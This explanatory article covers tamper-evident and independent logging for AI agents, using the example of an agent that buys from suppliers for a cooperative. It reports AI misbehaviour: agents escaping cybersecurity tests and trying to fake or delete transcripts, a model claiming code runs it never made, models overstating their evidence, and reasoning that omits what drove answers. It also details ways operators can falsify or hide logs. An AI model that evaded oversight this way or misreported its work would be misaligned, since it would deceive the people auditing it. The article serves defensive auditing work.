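A consistency proof shows that a newer version of a log contains everything in an older version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an auditor keeps the root of the four-entry log, and the firm then adds three entries. The new root is the hash of the old root joined with one hash that covers the three new entries. The firm supplies that second hash, and the auditor checks that it combines with the old root to give the new root. Most proofs need a few more hashes, because the older log doesn't usually fill a whole branch of the tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the upper limit as $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes for a log of $n$ entries, which is 7 for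 40 entries and 21 for a million.

Time-stamping services had used trees since the 1990s. Crosby and Wallach added a way to audit a log whose author nobody trusts, by demanding proof that each new root reflects the same past entries as the earlier ones. They stress that someone has to demand these proofs. An author who knows that nobody will ever check an entry can safely change it, whatever the structure of the log.

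Certificate Transparency put this kind of auditing into public use. A web certificate is a signed file that helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. A certificate issued to the wrong party lets an impostor pass as a bank. Issuers submit certificates to public logs, and browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks a log's signed receipt. Site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs don't prevent a bad certificate, but they make it hard to use one secretly. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents, the scheme now protects billions of certificates.

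### Anchoring

A firm that has the only copy of a log and its links can alter the log without detection, whether it uses a chain or a tree. It can change the 60 to 85, recompute the 39 later links and hand over a consistent chain, which takes a few milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. Haber and Stornetta recognized this problem in their own scheme, where the only remaining way to cheat was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

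The remedy, called anchoring, is to place the latest link or root with an outside party before anyone has a reason to lie. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested newspaper advertisements, since libraries in many places keep copies and nobody could alter them all. Surety has run a chain based on these ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with the current hash circled in the *New York Times*. Bayer and colleagues also imagined a company that chains its own accounting records and sends only the final value for each period to an outside service, and the agent recorders of 2026 work in nearly the same way.

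The firm could sign the log's root each midnight and email it to the cooperative's treasurer. If the firm later changed a quote from 12 March, the log would no longer produce the root the treasurer received that night, and the firm couldn't deny having sent that root because it had signed it. This costs nothing and is enough to settle disputes between the two. An outsider would still have to trust that the firm and the treasurer hadn't made up the emails together. Putting the root in a transaction on a public ledger removes the need for that trust, because neither of them can backdate the transaction.

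An anchor shows only that the data existed no later than a certain time. An entry dated 3 March that first appears under an anchor on 31 March could have been written on 30 March. To show that an entry is no older than a certain time, the log's author can include something that nobody could have predicted before then, as Bayer and colleagues proposed. For example, the log could begin each day with the hash of the ledger's latest block. That day's links can't be older than the block or newer than the midnight anchor, so the time they were created is known to within a day.

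The firm or an intruder can rewrite any entry made since the last anchor without leaving evidence. If the firm anchors its records every midnight, that includes everything from the current day. More frequent anchors shorten this window but cost more. Even a daily anchor makes lying considerably harder, because the firm has to falsify a quote before midnight, without knowing which purchases anyone will question.

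### Different versions for different readers

An author can also keep two logs. The firm might show the cooperative a log in which the lowest quote was 85 and show a tax inspector another in which it was 60. Each log has its own valid links, root and proofs, so the two readers can detect the discrepancy only by comparing roots.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest Certificate Transparency log can show inconsistent views to different clients. They conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms solve the problem. Crosby and Wallach recommend that auditors either exchange the signed roots they receive or get them from one public place.

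Another solution uses outside witnesses. Each witness keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both. As with any second record, this fails if the firm secretly controls the witnesses.

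A public ledger also helps prevent a firm from showing different logs to different readers, because everyone who reads the ledger sees the same anchors. But readers have to know which address to check. A firm could anchor one log from one address and a different log from another, then give each reader whichever address suits the firm. The contract between the firm and the cooperative should therefore name the address in advance.

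### Recorders for AI agents

Several 2026 systems apply these methods to AI agents. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) argues that evidence about an agent shouldn't depend only on records the agent can reach. Brömme cites an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of internal cybersecurity tests and got into outside systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts.

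Brömme's design captures an event, converts it to a standard form, hashes it, anchors the hash outside the agent's environment and issues a certificate that an auditor can check later. The standard form matters because a hash depends on every byte. If one program writes a price as "90" and another writes "90.0", an unaltered record will look altered. Brömme suggests anchoring risky events, such as approvals and calls to outside tools, immediately and batching routine ones. The paper describes an architecture and reports no measurements.

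Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and measured a system of this kind. For every action, the system records what the model proposed, which rules checked the proposal, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed as a result. It also records the sources and software involved and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because the format varies between providers and some may forbid customers to log it.

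The recorder links these events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them. It then combines the root of the new tree, $M_t$, with the previous combined value:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1}).$$

The 32-byte $R_t$ goes to a smart contract on a public ledger, along with a pointer to the previous value, so an auditor can tell whether a whole batch is missing. The contents of the events stay off the ledger.

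Recording an event takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Every hundredth event takes up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also builds and signs the anchor. These delays hardly matter to an agent that is waiting for a web server. Ledger fees make a bigger difference. Bindschaedler and colleagues project, from 100 transactions on a test version of Base, that anchoring 100,000 events would cost \$2.30 on a cheap ledger like Base and \$6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures depend on ledger fees and the price of Ethereum's currency, both of which fluctuate.

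Anchoring every 100 events suits a busy agent, which might produce that many in two minutes. The cooperative's agent logs 40 a month, so its first anchor would not come until mid-May. It should anchor on a fixed schedule instead. At the projected fees, a daily anchor through March would cost about 7 cents on the cheap ledger and about \$213 on Ethereum.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions and recorded how often the system noticed.

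| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits to the last entry because no later link depends on it. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the code works as intended. The first two columns also make the unanchored log look more secure than it is, because the forger in the editing tests didn't recompute the later links and hashes. A firm with full control of its server would recompute them and avoid detection, so the anchored column is the one that matters to the cooperative.

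The stated limits are more informative than the detection rates. The recorder doesn't capture actions that bypass it, and it can't protect entries written after an intruder has taken over. If the operator loses the stored events, the anchor proves only that a log once existed. An operator can also delay an anchor while deciding what to write, so someone has to watch for late ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the prototype with cheaper kinds of anchor, and they say that an ordinary time-stamping service or transparency log may be better if the parties can agree on one beforehand. The firm and the cooperative can agree on one because they already have a contract.

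*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals an agent's whole run in one signed package containing its model calls, tool calls and other recorded events. The system adds a timestamp from an outside authority and enters the package in a Merkle log whose roots independent witnesses also sign. It does not need a public ledger. In tests, the software rejected all three kinds of tampering tried: changing a recorded field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp.

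A package averaged 76 KB over 100 runs of an agent that decides whether software is ready for release. The effect on running time was too small to distinguish from normal variation in the model's speed. A follow-up study on a dedicated machine found a fixed overhead of about 4.6 seconds per process. This is negligible in an hour-long run but a nuisance if the agent starts a new process for each ten-cent purchase.

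Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false package, and that no later check will detect it. An earlier version of the software also missed three categories of events and reported no error. The system is still experimental, and no outside party has yet tried the procedure for checking a package without NovaFabric's software.

### Permanent records and the duty to delete

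A log may contain a member's name, a supplier's bank details or a password that the agent happened to read. Privacy law can require the firm to delete such data, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, and nobody can delete anything from a public ledger. The usual solution is to put only hashes on the ledger and store the contents elsewhere. The firm can then erase an entry's contents and keep its hash. An auditor can still verify the rest of the log and see that the entry existed, but can't read what it said.

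Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so that destroying the keys makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The recorder derives the keys for a batch of events from one batch key, and all the batch keys from one master secret. Deleting only an event's own key therefore doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key or the master secret can recompute the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this kind of erasure satisfies European data protection law. They say that depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data can reveal.

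Even a hash can reveal an erased entry. If the entry contained only the name of one of the cooperative's 200 members, anyone with its hash could hash all 200 names and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing prevents this, provided that the firm erases the number too.

A firm might also use privacy as an excuse to erase embarrassing entries. Crosby and Wallach's design addresses this by letting the parties agree on a deletion rule in advance, for example that entries of a certain type expire after a year. The log's author can then prove that every deleted entry fell under the rule. The proof relies on labels attached to entries when they were logged, so a false label would defeat it.

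### What a matching fingerprint guarantees

Suppose the firm hands over 40 entries in April, and hashing them produces the root that the firm anchored at midnight on 31 March. The auditor can conclude that these 40 entries existed by then and that nobody has changed, removed or reordered any of them since. This holds if the hash function is sound and the auditor took the root from the agreed place rather than from the firm.

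A log can match its anchored root and still be false or incomplete. If the harness wrote 85 instead of 60 at the moment of purchase, the hashes preserve the 85. If it had recorded only 39 of the 40 payments, those 39 entries would still have matched their anchored root.

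## Self-reported logs and records written by others

If the harness recorded 85 when a listed supplier had quoted 60, nobody can discover this from the log alone. But the supplier may have its own copy of the quote, which the firm can't edit.

A self-reported log is a record of the agent's actions written by the agent, its harness or its operator. An independent record covers the same actions but comes from a party that neither the agent nor the operator controls. The distinction depends on who wrote the record and who could have changed it before the auditor read it, not on its format or detail. A supplier's one-line email confirming a quote of 60 is an independent record, and the firm's own log is not, even if it runs to 400 pages and includes every prompt and tool call.

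### The rule in financial auditing

Auditors of company accounts make the same distinction. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the British text of the international standard ISA 500, treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company. *AS 1105*, from the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US-listed companies, rates evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence obtained only from inside the company. Both standards also rank originals above copies, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. Under both, questioning a company's staff is not normally enough by itself. If someone asks the agent in a chat window whether it kept to the supplier list, its answer is evidence of this weak kind.

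More evidence doesn't necessarily make up for poor quality, so the cooperative would gain little by asking the firm for a longer log.

The FRC calls these rules generalizations with important exceptions. An independent source may not know the facts, or the company may be able to influence it. Outside evidence can also be compromised before it reaches the auditor. In a confirmation, a third party answers the auditor directly in writing, and the auditor must keep control of the process. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* has a section on keeping that control, and a notice in the Federal Register (2023) mentions enforcement actions against auditors who broke confirmation rules such as this one. The cooperative's treasurer should likewise write to a supplier at an address the treasurer has found independently, because if the firm supplies the address, it might also write the reply.

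The standards rely on professional judgement and give no error rates. The international text is also changing. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) contains a new definition of audit evidence for digital records and stricter requirements for judging reliability. Comments are due by December 15, 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024–2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards.

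### Hard cases

Some records don't fall clearly on either side of the line.

A log that the firm signs every night is still a self-report, but the firm can't later disown what it signed. A signed log that shows a payment to an unlisted supplier is therefore strong evidence against the firm, while one that shows only proper payments is much weaker evidence in its favour. American courts make a similar distinction, since the hearsay rule generally doesn't exclude a party's own statement when the other side uses it against that party.

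A tool's output is harder to classify as self-reported or written by others. When a supplier's server sends a quote of 60, the number comes from an outsider, but the copy in the log comes from the harness, which could have changed it. The PCAOB has a rule for the equivalent problem in audits, where a company gives the auditor electronic information it received from someone else, such as a purchase order. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls that should have prevented this.

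That rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Before it took effect, the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) softened it by letting auditors skip the separate test if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that the information was modified in a way that would make it unreliable. The cooperative shouldn't allow this exception, because the firm controls the harness and benefits if its agent looks thrifty. A supplier could solve much of the problem by signing its quotes, since the harness could then omit a quote but couldn't alter it undetected.

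The firm may also rent its server from a cloud company that logs the server's activity. But the firm's administrator may be able to switch off logging, narrow what it covers or delete old entries, and the log is independent only to the extent that the firm can't do these things. If the firm downloads the log and emails it to the auditor, the firm has also had a chance to edit it, as it had with the supplier's quote.

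Records from a supplier that the firm owns, by contrast, look independent but aren't. The FRC says an auditor may need to consider relationships that give a company influence over an outside source. For outside specialists, the PCAOB names employment, financial, ownership and family ties. The supplier's own files won't reveal such a tie, so the treasurer has to look elsewhere, for example in a public register of companies. If the treasurer has only a ledger address, there is no company name to look up.

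### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes an agent's log. They gave five harnesses fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production systems in small code bases with artificial data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. Three harnesses (aider, cline and opencode) are products for programmers, and two (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) are research tools. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, which gave 140 primary runs. The team made another 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

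While each harness wrote its usual log, a separate process kept a second record that the harness couldn't change. The second record contained every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Dai and colleagues call it a ledger, but it is an ordinary database rather than a public ledger.

Three AI models from different vendors (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and a panel of 33 people then tried to work out what had happened in the runs, which they hadn't seen. Each person did one part of the work. Each reader received the harness's log, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final code changes. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it had worked on, judge whether anyone had altered the log, and quote the passages that supported their answers.

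The researchers also had language models inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including the five harnesses, to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None did. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the framework wrote about itself. A model from a second vendor agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. A human check of some related verdicts didn't cover these sixteen, and it fell just below the level of agreement that the researchers had required in advance. The sample excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

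To test whether a hash chain would help, the researchers made aider write false logs and chain the entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected, because a hash chain protects entries only after the harness has written them.

SWE-agent produced misleading logs even when no one had tampered with them. It accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent several in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Every entry in the resulting logs was true, and nothing in them indicated that anything was missing. Across 365 unaltered logs from all the harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly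 all of them from SWE-agent.

The same fault could hide an attempted payment. If a model requested payments to two suppliers at once and the harness rejected the request, the log might show only the single payment that followed, and the cooperative would not learn that its agent had tried to spend twice as much.

### What readers can tell from a log alone

A log helps show what went wrong. With it, the three models identified the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of the primary runs, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. In 11 of 14 runs, a majority of human readers identified the fault.

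Readers were much worse at noticing that a log was false. Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy, removing an item, rewriting one or adding something that never happened. Readers saw the original and the copy in separate sessions.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
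| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the dishonest logs, but it also flagged 42% of the honest ones. The gap between these two rates is about the same as Claude's.

False alarms matter more when few logs have been altered. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 logs, of which 50 have been altered. At Claude's rates, the auditor would catch about 24 of the 50 and wrongly suspect about 49 unaltered logs, so two of every three warnings would be mistaken. At Gemini's rates, the auditor would catch about 43 but wrongly suspect nearly 400.

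The researchers revised their altering script until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. A cruder forgery would probably be easier to spot. However, the script did not target the entries a dishonest operator would most want to hide.

Claude had more trouble detecting omissions than inventions in the 28 false aider logs. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, it called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of 13 honest logs. It flagged all 14 logs with an invented sentence. That sentence reported a test, but the log contained no test output, which gave Claude a reason to be suspicious. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

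### Comparing a log with an outside record

Software can compare a self-reported log with an outside record item by item, so nobody has to judge whether the log looks honest. An item missing from the log is an omission, and one that appears only in the log was invented or rewritten. The comparison needs a short rule for splitting each log format into items and a list of exemptions for text that the harness is allowed to add.

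In the cleanest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before the GPT-5.5 runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. Among the 84 unaltered logs, the check for inventions and rewrites flagged none, and the check for omissions flagged only SWE-agent logs that really had lost tool calls.

With zero false alarms in 84 logs, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3.5%, by the calculation used earlier for the agent's 40 payments. That calculation assumes the logs are independent, but these come from only fourteen tasks. Even so, the result is far better than any reader's.

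In an earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. That number fell to 1 when the researchers added exemptions they had written after seeing the logs. Adapting the method to a new kind of agent will probably produce similar false alarms at first.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the outside record and asked it to insert lies that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because it checked only whether the model had ever written that sentence. A stricter version, which counts each genuine item only once, caught all 50 lies in the next round but also flagged 2 of 21 honest cline logs.

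The hardest case was a harness that gave false results to the model as well as the log. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test output to a pass before it reached either one. The outside record of messages to the model therefore matched the false log, but the other half of the outside record showed that the test program had exited with a failure code. This check caught the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, and raised no alarms in 14 runs without falsified output.

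### From programming tasks to wallets

All of these agents wrote code, and none held a wallet. The runs were short, and the main tests assumed that the operator was honest and only the harness might misbehave. The firm that runs the cooperative's agent is also the party with a reason to lie, so an outside record kept on the firm's own server would not be independent of the firm.

Dai and colleagues did find one record that an operator can't edit, which is the copy of each call kept by the model's supplier. They retrieved the copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched their outside record exactly. If the cooperative opened the account with the supplier in its own name and let the firm's harness use it, the treasurer could fetch the copies without asking the firm. The firm might still send some calls through another account, and the treasurer wouldn't see those.

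The method should work well for payments. A harness has to submit every payment to the ledger, where the validators record it, so an invented or altered payment in the log would have no match there. Quotes are harder to check because they reach the model through the harness. If the harness changed a quote from 60 to 85 before passing it on, its log and the model company's copy would both contain 85, just as the false test result appeared in both records. Only the supplier's copy would still have 60. These are predictions from how the systems work, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with agents that spend money.

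### Models' reports on their own work

A log can be false even when the harness copies everything accurately, because much of what it copies is the model's own description of what it did. In 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code, yet the model repeatedly said it had run code. When testers challenged it, it often invented further details, including a laptop on which it had supposedly done a calculation.

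That was one early version of an older model, but newer models also misreport their work. Dai and colleagues asked each model reader to label which of its quotations were corroborated, meaning that they rested on something other than the agent's own words. They then used a fixed rule to locate each quotation and check who had written it. All three models overstated their evidence. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations corroborated when the true share was 69%, Gemini labelled 96% when it was 41%, and DeepSeek labelled 94% when it was 48%. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations didn't appear in the material.

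Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude would again overstate by at least 10 points, and it overstated by 30. People checked 100 of the rule's labels and agreed with 82, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but labelling errors of that size can't explain a gap of 55 points. The rule was also lenient because it counted tool output as corroborated even though the harness had filed it.

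A log can mislead the cooperative even when there is no intention to deceive. A model that writes "I compared all the suppliers" after comparing two of them may simply be producing the sentence that usually comes at the end of such a task. The cooperative also can't safely rely on a second model to read the log and grade the evidence, because these readers graded evidence badly.

### What self-reports are still good for

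If the cooperative ignored the firm's log and relied on outsiders, it would lose information nobody else has. Brömme calls self-reporting by agents "useful, but insufficient", and the list of who else has records of a March purchase supports both points.

| Fact about the purchase | Who else has a record | Main weakness of that record |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, time and receiving address | The ledger's validators | It doesn't name the supplier |
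| The quotes the agent received | Each supplier that quoted | The supplier may not keep old quotes, or may belong to the firm |
| What the harness sent the model and what came back | The company that supplies the model | It repeats any falsehood the harness sent |
| Why the agent chose that supplier | Nobody | |

The FRC recognizes the same difficulty with a company's managers, since there may be little outside evidence of what they intend. It suggests that auditors look at the managers' stated reasons, whether they have carried out their stated intentions in the past, and whether they can carry out their current ones.

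A model's stated reasons deserve extra caution. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the right answer into test questions and checked whether the models mentioned them in their written reasoning. Among answers that relied on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. A model's explanation can therefore leave out what determined its answer, even when everything in the explanation is true.

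The strongest argument for logs is that they help people repair faults, but the evidence is more mixed than the jump from 17% to 91% suggests. When Dai and colleagues gave the model readers the sandbox's own recording of the programs and files, without the harness's log, the models named the fault in 86%, 70% and 73% of runs, only 4 to 8 percentage points below their results with the log. That recording included whatever the harness had printed on the screen, so some self-reporting remained. Still, someone with a good outside recording may lose little by doing without the log. The cooperative has no such recording of the firm's server, so the firm's log is much more valuable to it.

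A log also commits the firm to a definite account before anyone checks. If the March log has 85 as the lowest quote and the supplier's file has 60, the treasurer knows which purchase to ask about, and the firm has to explain the difference. The auditing standards similarly require an auditor who finds two sources in conflict to do more work to resolve the conflict. Stated reasons can do the same when they are specific. If the agent wrote that it paid 85 because only that supplier sold hourly data, the treasurer can ask the cheaper supplier whether it also sold hourly data.

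## Showing that nothing was left out

The treasurer can only ask about purchases that appear in the firm's log. If the agent made a payment that the harness never recorded, the treasurer has no entry to compare with a supplier's file.

Auditors of company accounts treat missing entries as a separate problem from false ones. The IAASB's *ISA 315* (revised 2019), the international standard on finding where accounts are likely to be wrong, distinguishes occurrence from completeness. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened, and completeness means that the books contain every transaction they should.

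Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions, as a study guide from the accountancy body ACCA explains. To test whether recorded sales occurred, an auditor picks entries from the books and looks for the invoice, dispatch note and order behind each one. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customer orders and looks for each of them in the books, because checking recorded entries, however many, cannot reveal a sale that was never recorded.

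If the treasurer traces all 40 payments in the March report to real transfers, that shows only that those payments occurred. A completeness test has to start from a payment list that the firm didn't write.

### Why an operator's own records cannot prove completeness

Zhao and colleagues give short proofs of this point. Their model has an audited party, here the firm and its agent, which writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions but never records one it didn't take. The model also has independent writers, who accurately record whatever passes through them and whose records the audited party can't alter or forge. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

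An auditor uses only the log to check the claim that every March payment went to an approved supplier. The log shows 40 payments, all to approved suppliers. The agent may have made only those payments, or it may also have sent 190 to an unlisted address, with the harness leaving that payment out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so the auditor must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent made the extra payment, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

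Signatures and anchors don't change this, because the firm would sign and anchor exactly the same data in either history. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no signature, hash chain or outside checkpoint on the audited party's own entries can justify a verdict of "supported". For much the same reason, the hash chains that Dai and colleagues added to false logs verified every time.

Independent records don't help either, unless the missing action would have shown up in them. Suppose every approved supplier sends the treasurer a full statement of its March sales. A payment to an unlisted address wouldn't appear on any of those statements, so they too would be identical in both histories. In general, if an improper action could have happened without changing any independent record, a sound auditor can never find the claim supported.

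Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than proving it. If the treasurer's list is complete for a given date, and the ledger shows even one transfer that day to an address not on the list, then the claim is false, whatever other records are missing.

The proofs are short, and their conclusion wouldn't surprise an experienced auditor. They are still useful because they give a way to test any record an operator offers, by asking whether it would look different if the agent had done something improper and the operator had kept quiet about it. But the proofs cover only what can be known for certain, so a cooperative that has good reason to think its firm is honest can still reasonably act on an "undecidable" verdict when little money is at stake.

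### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proofs depend most on the independent writer being honest. If the writer is willing to omit an action to help the firm, the writer's records are the same in both histories, and support becomes impossible again. If the writer is also willing to invent actions, even a contradiction is unsafe, because the writer could frame an honest firm.

In Zhao and colleagues' email case, the independent writers are a mail gateway and an authorization server that other teams in the same company run. That separation may be enough for a manager checking on one department, but a customer of the company should treat all its teams as a single party.

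The assumption that an audited party never invents actions is also doubtful. A firm that charges a fee per purchase has a reason to log purchases that never happened. The impossibility results hold without this assumption, since giving the firm more ways to lie only adds to the histories that fit the same records. But a contradiction that relies on the firm's own entry becomes less certain, although firms seldom fabricate evidence against themselves.

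A public ledger comes close to the ideal independent writer for payments, because a transfer out of the agent's address takes effect only if the validators record it.

### Reconciling the March report

In April, the treasurer gets the March history of the agent's address from a source the firm doesn't run. The history shows 42 outgoing transfers totaling 3,980. The firm's report lists 40 payments totaling 3,600.

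The treasurer first tests occurrence by checking that each line of the report matches a transfer on the same date, for the same amount, to that supplier's address. All 40 lines match. To test completeness, the treasurer then crosses the matched transfers off the list of 42. Two are left, each for 190, which accounts for the difference of 380.

Each transfer must match a different line of the report. Otherwise, if the firm had paid a supplier 90 twice in one day and reported only one payment, a check could match both transfers to the same line and miss the omission. Comparing the number of payments and their total isn't enough either. If the firm had left out a payment of 190 to an unlisted address and invented one of 190 to an approved supplier, both figures would still agree with the ledger, and only matching in both directions would reveal the swap.

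The balance provides a cross-check. The address held 10,000 at the start of March, so by the report's figures it should hold 6,400 if nobody paid anything in. It holds 6,020, which is 380 less. The same arithmetic guards against an incomplete download of the history, because the transfers have to add up to the whole change in the balance. The firm could close the gap by depositing 380 of its own, but the deposit would appear on the ledger.

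The missing payment therefore contradicts the claim that the report lists every March transfer from the agent's address, though there could be an innocent explanation. Under ISA 315, auditors also check cut-off, which is whether transactions appear in the right period. A payment made at 22:30 Coordinated Universal Time on 31 March falls on 1 April in Berlin, so a firm that keeps Berlin time would put it in the April report. The claim would still be false as worded, but the treasurer could confirm the explanation by looking for the payment in April's report.

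The verdict on the supplier policy depends on where the two payments went:

- If either address was not on the approved list at the time, and the treasurer has a complete history of the list, the two payments contradict the claim.
- If both addresses were on the list, and the suppliers confirm all the addresses that the agent paid, the claim is supported. Leaving a payment out of the report doesn't in itself break the supplier policy.
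- If no copy of the old list survives, the claim is undecidable.

A payment of 190 is within the daily limit of 200 only if the agent spent no more than 10 on other things that day. The times on the ledger show which payments fell on the same day.

The ledger doesn't show whether the harness, an employee of the firm or an intruder used the agent's key. In a similar case from Zhao and colleagues, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the signed log lists three, but the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth because a person may have used the same account. The cooperative avoids this problem because its claim covers every transfer from the address, whoever made it. The ledger also doesn't show what the 380 bought, or whether the harness dropped the two entries through a fault or the firm removed them. Checking the agent's address also won't reveal payments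 from a second address that the firm never disclosed.

### Receipts for actions off the ledger

Much of what the agent does is not recorded on the ledger. It asks for quotes, downloads files and accepts suppliers' terms, and it might send members' details to a stranger. The other party is usually the only outsider who sees such an exchange, so its signed receipt would be valuable evidence.

The x402 payment protocol has an optional extension, *Signed Offers & Receipts*, in which the seller's server signs its price before the payment and signs a receipt when it delivers. But the server sends both to the buyer's software, which the firm runs, and the firm can leave out a receipt as easily as a log entry. For privacy, the receipt also omits the payment's transaction identifier by default, which makes it harder to match with the ledger.

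Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes putting the receipts somewhere the operator can't withhold them. Figuera is an independent researcher, and the protocol, called Sello, is a draft dated May 30, 2026 with an informal security analysis. For the cooperative, it would work like this:

1. The cooperative creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public key goes into the authorization token, a signed credential that the agent shows to suppliers. Anyone who swapped in a different key would break the token's signature.
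2. The agent calls a supplier's server and presents the token. The server checks it, then carries out or refuses the request.
3. The server writes a receipt that gives the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt with the cooperative's public key and signs the result with its own key.
4. The server submits the signed receipt to a public log, a Merkle tree whose roots independent witnesses also sign.
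5. Later, the cooperative hashes the token and asks the log for all entries that carry this hash. It checks each entry's inclusion proof and the supplier's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

The firm can't forge a receipt without a supplier's signing key, and it can't remove a receipt from the log unnoticed. Strangers can see which service signed each entry and which entries share a token, but they can't read the contents. Since a receipt holds only hashes of the request and response, the cooperative still needs the firm's own log to learn what the agent asked for. It can then hash the logged request and compare the result with the receipt.

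Creating and verifying receipts takes little computation. On an Apple M2 laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. A receipt takes up 467 bytes, and verifying 100,000 of them would take about 32 seconds. These tests used a stand-in log inside the same program, so the times don't include reaching a real log. A service could submit its receipts in the background so the agent wouldn't have to wait.

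Figuera acknowledges several gaps. If the agent avoids services that issue receipts, the cooperative finds an empty log and can't tell whether the agent was idle. A service that colludes with the operator can sign false receipts. The best defence is that an action often involves several services, all of which would have to collude. The log's operator could also hold 20 matching receipts and return only ten, and all ten would pass every check. To rule that out, the cooperative would have to download the whole log, have services publish to several logs, or get a signed statement from the log's operator that the answer is complete. The first version of Sello doesn't guarantee that the log returns every matching receipt.

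The lookup by token creates another gap, because the cooperative can't find receipts for purchases a firm makes with a credential the cooperative doesn't know about. The cooperative should also control who issues the token, because a firm that issued it could put in its own encryption key.

The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests three incentives: regulators could require receipts, payment systems could settle only transactions that have them, or customers could pay more to services that issue them. Services can already issue receipts with a few lines of code using the Sello package for Python, which reached version 0.1.13 in June 2026. For agents that hold money, the link to payment looks the most practical incentive, since x402 sellers can already sign receipts and would only need to publish them.

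### PeerReview

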